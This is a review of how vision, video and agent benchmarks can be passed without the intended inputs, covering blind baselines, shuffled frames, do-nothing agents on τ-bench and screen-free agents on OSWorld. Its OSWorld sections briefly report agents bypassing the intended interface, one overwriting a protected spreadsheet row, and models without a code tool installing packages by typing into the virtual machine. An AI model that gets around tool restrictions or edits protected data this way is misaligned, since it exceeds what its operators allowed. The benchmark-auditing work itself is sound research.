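Some newer benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions about each. Three drew to some extent on the original question. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, so it couldn't copy any clues to the answer from the original wording.

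Six small open models scored only 1% to 9% on these questions without the images. Adding the images raised each model's average score across the four kinds of question by 16 to 45 points. On the original questions, the models scored 5% to 9% without the images and 40% to 69% with them.

This is good evidence that small models need the images, but Singla and colleagues ran the blind test only on small models, and larger ones might do better without the images. The hardest questions, which were written from the image alone, are also a weak test of image use for most of these models. Five of the six scored only 10% to 16% on them even with the image, so the ablation had little accuracy to remove. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for these questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other kinds. A question can get a low blind score because it is hard or unclear,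 as well as because it needs the image.

When designers filter questions, they can easily confuse difficulty with dependence on the image. To build KMMMU, a benchmark of Korean exam questions, Lee and colleagues started with about 68,000 questions and gave them to four multimodal models in turn. They removed each question as soon as one model got it right, which left 3,466. The best open model they tested scored 42.05% on these.

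This filter removes many questions that a model could answer from text, since a model that can answer without the image can usually answer with it. But it also removes easy questions that need the image and keeps hard questions whose image is irrelevant. For example, all four models could fail a question about an obscure point of Korean law, which would keep it in the benchmark even if the image added nothing. The low scores on KMMMU therefore show that it is hard, but measuring how much of the difficulty is visual requires comparing scores with and without the images.

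Wording matters a lot on some KMMMU questions. Lee and colleagues translated the text of 200 questions about Korean matters into English and left the images unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 58.0% to 40.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of local terms and references that the models had used to link the questions to relevant knowledge.

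Other new benchmarks have the same flaws as older ones. *NepOOC-M*, a benchmark for spotting images used out of context, pairs each photograph with one accurate and one misleading caption. Because each photograph appears with both labels, a model can't find the right label from the photograph alone. But this pairing doesn't balance the captions, and a text-only model scored 94.65 out of 100, about the same as the best multimodal model at 94.56.

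Most of the task was about punctuation. A simple classifier that used stylistic features, such as whether a caption ended with a full stop, scored 92.5. When the paper's author, Sanjeev Khatiwada, removed all punctuation and retrained the two larger models, their scores fell by about 21 points. The accurate and misleading captions differed in style, much as the hypotheses in SNLI did.

### Answering from the image without the question

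In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models needed both the image and the question on 23 benchmarks. They replaced the image, the question or both with those from another item, and left the answer options unchanged.

In one of their examples, the original question is about the relationship between two creatures in a picture, with the options competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory. They replaced the question with "Where is the giraffe located in the picture?" The model still chose "symbiotic", the right answer to the original question, which it hadn't seen.

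They gave the questions to three models from the open Cambrian-1 family and took the majority answer. The table shows the results for four benchmarks. POPE's questions are about whether particular objects are in a photograph, AI2D uses science diagrams, and MMBench covers a wide range of visual skills.

| Benchmark | Right image and question | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
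| POPE | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| AI2D | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench (Chinese version) | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |

On AI2D, the models kept about 69% of their above-chance accuracy with the wrong diagram, counting their score with both inputs wrong as chance. On MMBench, they kept only 12% with the wrong image but 81% with the wrong question. The models could usually answer MMBench questions by choosing the option that best matched the picture, but a blind run, which removes only the image, would make the benchmark look like a good test of combining image and text.

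Singla and colleagues also took some of their images from AI2D, yet their models scored below 10% on the original questions without the images. The difference is probably because Madaan and colleagues gave their models options to choose from, whereas Singla and colleagues' models had to produce their own answers, which another model judged against a reference.

Designers had tried to rule out text shortcuts in several of the benchmarks that models could answer without the right question, including MMStar and MMMU-Pro. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have introduced image shortcuts. Their results show that these benchmarks have this weakness, but not that the filtering caused it. Visual7W had the same weakness in 2016, before designers used such filters. Removing questions answerable from text would also raise the share answerable from the image, even if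 it created no new ones.

Whether this is a serious flaw depends on what the benchmark is for. A model that picks "symbiotic" from the picture has to recognise something in it, so the item still tests vision to some degree. But it is a poor test of whether the model can find the particular detail a question asks about.

Newer models still have this problem. Qwen3-VL-8B, released in late 2025, scored 88% on the Chinese MMBench with the right inputs and 75% with the wrong question, compared with 76% and 68% for the smallest Cambrian-1 model. Madaan and colleagues also show a few cases in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given "none" as an option. In one, the question was about the air temperature on a cold, rainy day, but the picture was unrelated and the other options were tastes. Both models chose "sour", and one model's explanation described the question about temperature as a distraction.

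Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to need both inputs: POPE, MME, V* and a set of questions about photographs from the COCO collection. POPE and MME include several questions about the same image, some with the answer "yes" and others "no". A model given only the image cannot tell which answer is correct, just as a blind model could not choose between the two clip-art scenes in a balanced pair.

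An overall score near chance can hide questions that a model can answer from text. On COCO questions about the relative position of two objects, the Cambrian-1 models scored 54% with the wrong image, compared with 32% with both inputs wrong. On counting questions, they scored 4% with the wrong image, compared with 22% with both inputs wrong. These differences partly cancel out in the average, so COCO looks well balanced even though the text of its position questions reveals much of the answer.

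## How many frames, and in what order, does a video benchmark need?

Most current video benchmarks need more than one frame, but on many of them a model does almost as well with the frames in random order. This matters because the answers in a video benchmark are usually supposed to depend on change over time. For instance, a single frame doesn't show whether a door is opening or closing.

A video model normally receives a sample of still frames, often about 32, instead of the whole recording. Testers can therefore remove information in stages before trying a blind run, which removes the video entirely. They can shuffle the frames, which keeps every picture but loses the sequence, or show the model a single frame, which still includes the setting and the objects. A large drop in score after shuffling means the questions depend on the order of the frames, and a large drop with a single frame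 means they require several frames.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) measured both drops for two families of small open models on TempCompass, a set of questions about short clips.

| Type of question | Points lost with one frame (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) | Points lost with shuffled frames (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an object's attributes | 46 / 52 | 37 / 37 |
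| Order of events | 29 / 21 | 33 / 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 / 19 | 14 / 12 |
| Speed | 11 / 11 | 5 / 1 |
| Action | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 |

The models needed several frames to answer questions about speed, but shuffling those frames made little difference. On action questions, neither shuffling the frames nor using only one lowered scores much, partly because the models could already answer about half of these questions without the video, where chance is 29%. On questions about the order of events, the models did better with one frame than with all the frames shuffled. The one frame was always the first, which shows what happened first, so a tester should also try a frame from the middle.

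### Training on one frame

Action recognition researchers had already found that a model could identify diving from the presence of a swimming pool. In 2022, two groups tested whether models could rely on similar cues in tasks that combine video and language.

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained the model Singularity on one randomly chosen frame from each video. It had to answer questions about videos and find the video that matched a description (retrieval). At test time it received 12 frames, or 32 for the longest videos in the retrieval task, but ignored their order, so the test was closer to a shuffled-frames baseline than to a single-frame one.

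Singularity matched or beat most existing video models. On DiDeMo, a retrieval dataset, it ranked the right video first 47.4% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a model trained on a similar amount of data with eight frames per video. On the question-answering dataset ActivityNet-QA, a version of Singularity with more training data scored 43.1%, compared with 41.4% for a model trained on five frames per video and about ten times as much data.

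Those models differed in many ways besides the number of frames. A fairer comparison is with a version of Singularity that trained on four frames and could represent their order. The table gives question-answering accuracy and, for retrieval, how often the right video ranked first.

| Task | Trained on one frame | Trained on four frames |
|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT retrieval | 36.8% | 39.9% |
| DiDeMo retrieval | 47.4% | 49.2% |
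| ActivityNet Captions retrieval | 43.0% | 45.9% |
| MSRVTT question answering | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| ActivityNet question answering | 41.8% | 43.4% |
| New task: action and objects | 36.4% | 44.1% |
| New task: action only | 42.0% | 77.0% |

On the five existing tasks, the four-frame version gained at most 3.1 points, and some of that may come from an extra round of training on videos. Lei and colleagues built the last two tasks from Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of people handling objects. One used full descriptions, such as "Throwing keys in the air and catching it". The other replaced the object with "[something]", so a model couldn't find the clip by looking for keys. The four-frame version scored 35 points higher on this second task, which shows that the one-frame version's success elsewhere depended on what the older datasets required.

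Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, pointed out that a random frame may be blurred or show nothing useful, so a random-frame baseline can underestimate how well a model can do with one frame. They built a probe that picks a good frame. CLIP, an image model they left unchanged, converts each of a handful of frames into a list of numbers. A small network takes these lists in no particular order and selects one frame, and the probe picks the answer whose text best matches that frame.

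The probe outperformed recent video models on standard benchmarks. It could also answer some of the "why" questions in NExT-QA, a benchmark meant to test understanding of causes and time, by recognising a scene or an object. Buch and colleagues used the questions it got wrong to identify a part of NExT-QA that needs more than one frame. The probe scores higher than a random-frame baseline because it trains on the dataset, so it can learn the dataset's regularities, and because it processes several frames before selecting one. Its success on a question shows that one well-chosen frame is enough to answer it, but a model still has to find that frame.

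### Removing and shuffling frames

General-purpose models made these checks possible without any training. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) audited NExT-QA and MVBench, whose 20 tasks were meant to require reasoning about time, and introduced a replacement, TVBench. The table shows the paper's results for three models, including Tarsier-34B, an open model made for video.

| Benchmark | Model | Chance | Text only | One random frame | Shuffled frames | Full video |
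|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | GPT-4o | 27.3% | 34.8% | 47.8% | – | 49.1% |
| MVBench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.3% | 38.2% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 60.5% |
| MVBench | Tarsier-34B | 27.3% | 35.7% | 45.1% | 61.2% | 67.6% |
| NExT-QA | Tarsier-34B | 20.0% | 47.6% | 71.3% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| TVBench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.3% | 33.6% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 47.6% |
| TVBench | Tarsier-34B | 33.3% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 55.5% |

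On NExT-QA, Tarsier kept 87% of its above-chance accuracy with one random frame and 99% with shuffled frames. On MVBench, it kept 84% with shuffled frames but only 44% with one frame. Many of the MVBench questions therefore needed several frames, but in any order.

GPT-4o kept 94% of its above-chance accuracy on MVBench with one frame. This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because GPT-4o was poor at using video. It scored only 39.9% on TVBench with the full video, well below Tarsier. A model that gains little from extra frames will make any benchmark look as if it needs only one frame, so testers should run these baselines on a model that is good with video.

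Some of MVBench's text shortcuts resemble those in early image datasets. In its action-counting task, the correct answer was "3" for 90 of 200 questions. GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times without seeing the videos and scored 44.0%, while the best video model scored 46.5%. ChatGPT helped write the questions for 11 of the 20 tasks, and some of its wrong options were implausible.

For TVBench, Cores and colleagues wrote questions from fixed templates and chose wrong options that also fit the individual frames. If a video moves from one scene to another, for example, the options are the same two scenes in either order. A model can see both scenes in shuffled frames but can't tell which came first.

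Playing the videos backwards didn't change Tarsier's score on MVBench, but lowered its score on TVBench to 27.2%, below chance. On questions about which way an object was moving, its score fell from 48.3% to 4.3%. The model was evidently using the direction of motion, which now pointed to a wrong answer. A drop below chance is stronger evidence of this than a drop to chance, which could also happen if the model merely couldn't interpret the altered video.

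A low single-frame score can be misleading if the model can't answer the questions with the full video either. In *TIME*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark TIMEBench by showing three models each question with one random frame and removing the question if at least two answered correctly. Another model, VideoLLaMA 2, then scored below chance both with one frame and with black images, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that TIMEBench has few shortcuts. But VideoLLaMA 2 scored only 27.4% with the full video, against a chance score of 28.3%, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose in the ablations. The filter probably removed many static questions, but we can't confirm that from this model's scores.

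### Results across many benchmarks

The widest audit, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks on up to 300 questions each. It gave models increasingly informative partial inputs and counted a benchmark as broken once a model came within 5 points of the score that Gemini 3.5 Flash got from the video. Thirty-five benchmarks broke before models received any images. Another 27 broke with one frame or written captions of the frames, and 15 more with shuffled frames or a tenth of the video. The other 38 passed every test.

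Models given one frame scored within 5 points of their full-video score on only 8 of the 78 benchmarks with both scores. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy much less. On 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy with shuffled frames, and 78% with one continuous tenth of the video. So most of these benchmarks needed more than one frame, but typically didn't need the frames in order.

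These percentages are raw ratios, but correcting for chance changes little when so much of the score remains. On a four-option benchmark with a full score of 60%, keeping 96% of that score would mean scoring 57.6%, a chance-corrected retention of 0.93. Keeping 78% would mean a corrected retention of 0.62.

*What Happens When* (2025) had found a similar pattern with two sizes of an older open model, LLaVA-OneVision, which kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. But seven benchmarks that claim to test reasoning about time reached the shuffling stage of the audit by Song and colleagues, and shuffling lowered scores by at least a quarter on six of them.

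A high shuffled score has two other possible explanations. One is that answering the questions requires the frame order, but the model can't use it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compared general models with specialised vision-only models on clips of facial expressions. Shuffling the frames barely affected the general models, one of which went from 0.455 to 0.453 on the DFEW dataset. The specialised models' scores fell sharply, so the frame order contained useful information.

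The other explanation is that the model guesses the order from what it knows about the world. TempCompass includes 95 clips that run backwards, such as a time-lapse of construction work that looks like a demolition. When Rahman tested the smallest Molmo2 model, its accuracy was 56% on these clips and 79% on the originals. In 73% of its errors on the reversed clips, it gave the answer that would be right if the clip ran forwards, about twice the rate expected from random errors. On ordinary videos, guessing this way leads to correct answers whether or not the frames are in order.

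A large drop in accuracy after shuffling doesn't prove that a model follows the pictures either. Video models also attach a position number to each frame's data. Rahman reversed the frames but kept the original numbers, so the two conflicted. On questions about the direction of movement, the smallest Qwen3-VL model followed the reversed pictures 61% of the time and the position numbers 6% of the time. The smallest Molmo2 model followed the pictures 5% of the time and the numbers 62%. Shuffling had reduced the two families' accuracy on TempCompass by similar amounts, so the standard baselines couldn't have revealed this difference.

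### Does it matter which frames the model sees?

*TEMPCORE* (Ok and Lee, 2025, revised 2026) scored individual questions in six existing benchmarks by whether the choice of frames mattered. Ok and Lee used SigLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, to compare every frame with the question and its correct answer. Eight small models then answered each question twice, once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst.

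A question's frame-selection score is the share of models that were right with the best frames minus the share that were right with the worst. If six of the eight models were right with the best frames and three with the worst, the score is 6/8 − 3/8, or 0.375. Ok and Lee count a question as sensitive to frame choice if its score is above 0.15 or below −0.15, which requires a net difference of at least two models.

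The language-independence score is one minus the share of models that answered correctly when grey images replaced the frames. If two of the eight models were right, the score is 0.75. A question with a score of 0.5 or less counts as answerable from text. This is a fairly loose standard, since eight models guessing independently on a four-option question would meet it about 11% of the time.

The two scores are nearly uncorrelated, with rank correlations between −0.10 and 0.10 on every benchmark. This makes sense because a question can require the video without requiring particular frames. If the answer is visible throughout, any frame will do. The scores also differ on questions that no model can answer, which get the highest language-independence score and a frame-selection score of zero.

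| Benchmark | Answerable from text | Needs the video, but any frames will do | Better with the best-matching frames | Worse with the best-matching frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 33.4% | 61.0% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| NExT-QA | 37.0% | 55.7% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| EgoSchema | 20.2% | 60.6% | 16.6% | 2.6% |
| LongVideoBench | 36.6% | 43.9% | 15.3% | 4.2% |
| Video-MME | 31.3% | 43.0% | 21.8% | 3.9% |
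| MLVU | 35.6% | 33.4% | 25.2% | 5.8% |

Ok and Lee call the questions in the fourth column "temporally grounded". These questions make up 4.3% to 25.2% of a benchmark, depending on which one. Adding the last column gives the share of questions that are sensitive to frame choice in either direction, which ranges from 5.5% on MVBench to 31.0% on MLVU.

The low figures for benchmarks with short videos probably understate how many questions depend on time. To keep the comparison fair, the method spreads both the best and worst sets of frames across the video, so in a clip shorter than 32 seconds, each set contains at least one frame from every second. Both sets would then show a door opening, and a question about whether it opened or closed would seem not to depend on which frames were chosen.

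The method can also count questions that don't involve change. If a car appears briefly in an hour-long video, a model's answer about its colour depends heavily on which frames the model gets, but one frame showing the car is enough. Ok and Lee therefore don't claim to measure reasoning about time. Their scores are better evidence of whether a model has to find the right moment, which the three long-video benchmarks at the bottom of the table test more than MVBench and NExT-QA do.

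### Pairs of videos with opposite answers

Designers can also build order into the questions from the start. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 sets, each with two videos and two questions. The videos in a set show the same people, objects and background but differ in how events unfold. In one set, a girl walking in a park gradually speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. The questions are "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?", and each has a different correct answer for each video. This design applies the idea behind the 2015 balanced image pairs to time.

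Each set gives four combinations of video and question. Under a measure called instance accuracy, a model earns credit for a set only if it gets all four right. Every question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would earn credit with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6.3%.

As with the image pairs, a blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero on this measure, although its ordinary accuracy is exactly 50%. An instance accuracy below 6.3% is therefore expected from a model that has no useful input but answers consistently.

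| Input to GPT-5 | Ordinary accuracy | Same question right for both videos | Instance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 77.3% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

All three ablations reduced GPT-5's ordinary accuracy to about 50%, so neither the text nor the still pictures helped much. Given only the question, GPT-5 was right for both videos 9.4% of the time. It could do this only by giving different answers to identical prompts, so these successes were luck.

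Unlike the TIMEBench result, these low scores come from a model that can do much of the task. With the full videos, GPT-5 scored 46.3% and people scored 98.2%, so the questions are answerable. GPT-5's ordinary accuracy was 77.3%, but under the stricter measure it failed on more than half of the sets.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on DyBench, another paired benchmark. A model scored 58.1% with the full videos, 13.2% with shuffled frames, 7.4% with one frame and 1.1% with text only. Chance was 13.3%.

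TimeBlind's clips average only 8.5 seconds, and every question is designed to depend on time. It is a good test of whether a model can perceive brief changes, but not of how well the model handles long recordings or the mix of questions people usually ask about videos.

### When one frame is enough

Many real questions about videos, such as what colour a car was or what was written on a whiteboard, need only one frame. A benchmark for general video understanding can reasonably include such questions, and removing them all would make it less like ordinary use. Whether a high single-frame score is a fault depends on what the benchmark claims to test.

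High scores from random frames are a fault when a benchmark claims to test order, cause or movement. MVBench's tasks were supposed to require reasoning about time, so such scores contradict its stated purpose. They would be less of a problem for a benchmark of scene recognition, if they were well above the blind scores. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake a text shortcut for use of the picture. In the audit by Song and colleagues, a single frame scored a median of only 3.3 points above the best blind result.

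For long videos, how the tester picked the frame also matters. If a random frame usually works, the answer is visible almost everywhere or the text gives it away, and the length of the video adds little difficulty. If only a carefully chosen frame works, the question tests whether a model can search a long recording, which is a useful ability even though answering then takes only one frame. Song and colleagues found that, of 30 benchmarks whose videos averaged at least five minutes, scores on 18 rose by 5 points or more when the model received more than 32 frames, and scores on 9 were still rising at 600.

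Designers can keep both kinds of question if they label them. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark about dementia care, gives GPT-4o each question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. Each condition runs five times with the options rearranged, and GPT-4o passes only if it is right every time. A question is labeled "temporal" if GPT-4o needs the ordered frames, and "semantic" if one frame or shuffled frames are enough. The labels depend on GPT-4o's abilities, so a stronger model might answer some of the "temporal" questions from a single frame. Still, the labels let designers require a low single-frame score only on the questions meant to test temporal understanding.

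## Can an agent benchmark be passed without seeing or acting?

An agent can pass parts of some well-known benchmarks without seeing its environment or acting in it. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. On OSWorld, a popular test of computer use, an agent that never saw the screen did as well as one that worked from screenshots. These results have different causes, so it matters exactly what the tester removed.

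A tester can remove the input from an image question by taking away its one picture. An agent alternates between looking at its environment and acting, often dozens of times in one task, and a tester can interrupt this loop in four ways.

| Ablation | What the agent still has | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the observation | The task and the ability to act | The agent can succeed without seeing its surroundings |
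| Remove the action | Nothing, because it ends the task at once | Some tasks pass by default |
| Remove the environment | The text of the task | The wording or general knowledge is enough |
| Replace the channel | A different way in, such as typed commands instead of the screen | The tasks do not depend on the intended channel |

Replacing the channel is the mildest ablation, because an agent that types commands can still read files and check its results. Its success shows only that a high score is poor evidence of skill with a screen, not that the environment is unnecessary.

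### Embodied agents without vision

The early examples involve agents that move through simulated buildings. In embodied question answering, an agent starts at a random place in a house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to find the object before answering.

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand et al., 2018) removed the environment entirely. Its simplest baseline found the same question, or the closest match, in the training data and gave that question's most common answer. This scored 48.5%, compared with 17.2% for always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset. The table compares the lookup with two published agents, which started at different distances from the object.

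| Method | 10 steps away | 30 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN | 50.2% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Neural Modular Control | 53.6% | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| Question lookup | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

The agents did better than the lookup only when they started close to the object. The dataset excluded questions with very predictable answers, but the answers to the remaining questions were still unevenly distributed, and all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set.

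The images contained useful information. A model that received the last five frames of the shortest route to the object scored up to 56.5%, 8 points more than the lookup. The agents, which had to find their own way, mostly lost this advantage. So the environment added little partly because the agents were weak, like the image networks of 2015, and not only because of the questions.

Scoring navigation separately from answers makes the problem easy to notice. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) compared several methods on both, and the question-only baseline gave the best answers but navigated no better than chance.

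*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) tested models on three benchmarks with one input at a time, replacing the other inputs with zeros. On an expanded version of the same question-answering dataset, a model with the question and the right images scored 64.0%. With only the question it scored 48.8%, and with only the images 44.2%. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. If that counts as chance, the question-only model kept 0.66 of the full model's above-chance accuracy.

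On another dataset, IQUAD V1, the full model scored 88.3% in new rooms and the question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as the baseline of common answers. The room arrangements were generated at random, so the wording of a question gave no information about its answer. This worked for the same reason as the balanced image pairs, which is that the dataset was built with control over what the agent would see.

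Thomason and colleagues also tested navigation, where an agent without vision can still move. In the Matterport Room-to-Room task, an agent follows written directions through photographs of a real house. The researchers trained some agents by always moving them along the correct route, whatever they had predicted. Other agents followed their own choices during training and learned which move would have put them back on the shortest path.

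| Training | Inputs | Success in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct route | Directions and vision | 27.1% | 19.6% |
| Correct route | Directions only | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Own choices | Directions and vision | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Own choices | Directions only | 15.4% | 13.9% |

With the first kind of training, the agent without vision did better in new houses than the agent with it, but with the second, vision added about 8 points. A researcher who tried only one method would have reached a wrong or incomplete conclusion about whether vision helps. When each agent gets the training that suits it best, they score about the same in new houses, at 22.1% and 21.8%, and vision helps only in familiar ones.

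The agent without vision still knew its previous move and which moves were available, so it could tell when a wall blocked the way forward. An agent with only this information, and no directions, reached the goal in 17.1% of new houses. The published baseline, which picked a random direction and walked up to five steps, reached it in 16.3%. The trained agent had learned patterns in the routes, for example that a left turn rarely follows a right turn.

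Vision mattered far more in a set of simulated kitchens, where the agent had to approach a fridge, a bin or a microwave. In familiar kitchens, the full agent succeeded 77.7% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the agent without vision.

### An agent that does nothing

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules, and looks up or changes records in a database. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one. For some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

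Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The scorer checks for an unchanged database and requires no particular reply, so an agent that ends the conversation at once also passes. Zhu and colleagues tested a do-nothing agent, which passed 38% of the airline tasks this way and 6.0% of the retail tasks.

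An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. The lower score doesn't make the GPT-4o agent useless, because the do-nothing agent can't pass any task that calls for a change. But the total alone doesn't rule out that all of the GPT-4o agent's passes came from tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing.

The problem gets worse under τ-bench's stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent passes it on every one of several attempts. A real agent that sometimes fails scores lower as the number of attempts rises, while the do-nothing agent stays at 38%.

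In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later reported that an empty run passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, slightly below Zhu and colleagues' 6.0%. If Zhu and colleagues also used 115 tasks, their figure would be about seven tasks. The cause of the difference is unclear, but the teams may have used different versions of the benchmark or divided by different totals.

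Either way, the problem is much smaller in τ-bench's retail domain than in its airline domain, because fewer retail tasks call for a refusal. A single figure for the whole benchmark would hide this difference.

Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing can still be useful. They test restraint, because an agent that acts on other tasks can fail these by making the forbidden change. But passing them doesn't show that the agent understood the rules. A scorer could check for understanding by requiring the agent to say that it is refusing and why.

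According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, about 8% of the benchmark's tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to state that they are infeasible. An agent that gives no response should therefore fail these tasks. But an agent that called every task infeasible would pass about 8% of the benchmark, so a tester should try giving the same response to every task as well as giving none.

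WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has a similar flaw with a different cause. Some of its questions have no answer, so the correct response is "N/A", but the language model that grades the responses also accepts an empty one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks.

The score of an agent that does nothing is a better baseline for an agent benchmark than zero, even though an agent has no list of options to guess from. On the airline tasks, that score is higher than the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. In their checklist for agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the results of trivial agents.

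### OSWorld without the screen

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual computer running Linux and an instruction such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The scorer checks only the final state of the machine, so an agent can reach that state by any method. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent can click through windows and menus, as people would for most of these tasks.

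Epoch AI read all 361 tasks in a version of the benchmark from after its major update in July 2025. It judged that about 15% need only a terminal, the window for typing commands, and that in another 30% an agent could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short programs. In one task, for example, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but it can then do the rest with a few lines of Python.

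Some of the terminal tasks are there on purpose. In one, for example, a user asks for help force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. These tasks belong in a test of general computer use, but a model could improve on them without getting better at using a screen.

These percentages are reviewers' judgements about the tasks, not measurements of what an agent would score without the screen. One reviewer sorted all the tasks, a second checked a random sample, and the published figures reflect how often the two agreed.

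*WeaveBench* (2026) ran OSWorld with two agents built on the same model. One saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The other saw no images and worked only through commands and code, including a programming interface for controlling the web browser. The agent without screenshots passed 79.1% of the tasks, and the agent with them passed 77.3%.

This is much more than the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI thought an agent could do entirely or mostly by typing. The browser interface probably explains some of the difference, since it let the agent operate websites without looking at them. A stronger model can also find command-line solutions that a reviewer wouldn't think of.

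The scoring may also matter. Another AI model, rather than OSWorld's own checkers, judged whether each agent had done what the user wanted. This was a reasonable choice because the checkers sometimes fail successful runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 57 OSWorld runs that the checkers had failed and found that 8 had succeeded through valid alternative solutions the checkers missed. An agent that avoids the screen is likely to produce such solutions more often, so the original checkers could make the screen look more necessary than it is.

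But a model judge can be too lenient, so 79.1% can't be compared with published OSWorld scores. The comparison between the two agents is more reliable because both had the same judge. Despite their equal totals, the agents may have passed different tasks, since some tasks may need the screen and others may be easier without it.

The successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It is meant mainly to test how well agents operate the graphical interface. All the agents receive screenshots, and some tasks seem to depend on them. In one, the agent has to close a pop-up that keeps moving around a booking page.

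The agents still did much of the work without using the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% of its effort on those and 37% on the graphical interface. In about a third of the 216 runs by these two models, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see.

Bypassing the interface sometimes backfired. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet file's data directly and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new rows. On another task, agents could succeed either through the interface or by editing the underlying data.

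*OSWorld 2.0* therefore made its computer-use tasks harder to pass by shortcut, but it didn't restrict agents to the screen. The best completion rate at its release was 20.6%, compared with around 80% on the original. As with the Korean exam questions, difficulty doesn't show that the tasks require the input in question, here the screen. Measuring that would take a run without the screen, like the one on the original OSWorld.

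Other comparisons suggest that the answer depends heavily on which tasks the designer picks. *OpenComputer* (2026) selected 343 tasks in 14 applications that an agent could do using either the screen or commands. Agents that used the screen still passed more tasks than an agent that used commands, but they took 288 seconds or more per task, compared with 141 for the agent that used commands.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the opposite on phones, where every command-line agent beat every screen-using agent. But its 45 tasks, such as filtering many items by several conditions, were chosen to favour commands. The result is useful for someone deciding how to build a phone agent, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary phone benchmarks need the screen.

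A designer who wants to test screen use specifically has to rule out other ways of completing the task. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) explicitly requires its screen-only agents to make every change through the application's visible interface and forbids them from opening a terminal or scripting console, even by clicking on one. Taking away an agent's tools may not be enough. Epoch AI saw models that had no tool for running code install programming packages by typing into the virtual computer.

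Such a rule would be a mistake in a benchmark that tests whether an agent can get office work done. Users rarely care whether the agent filled the cells by clicking or with a program, as long as the file is right. But it is wrong to present the same score as evidence that the agent can use a graphical interface, a skill it would need for software that can only be used through one.

### Tasks that hardly need the environment

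A tester can also give an agent access to only a small part of its environment. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) tried simple search agents on web benchmarks. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (also 2025) gave models the description of a software bug without the code and asked which file was at fault. An agent would normally explore the project to find that file.

If a search engine is enough to pass the benchmark, it may still be a fair test of finding information, since people look things up in the same way. But it is a poor test of operating websites, which requires filling in forms, applying filters and recovering from mistakes.

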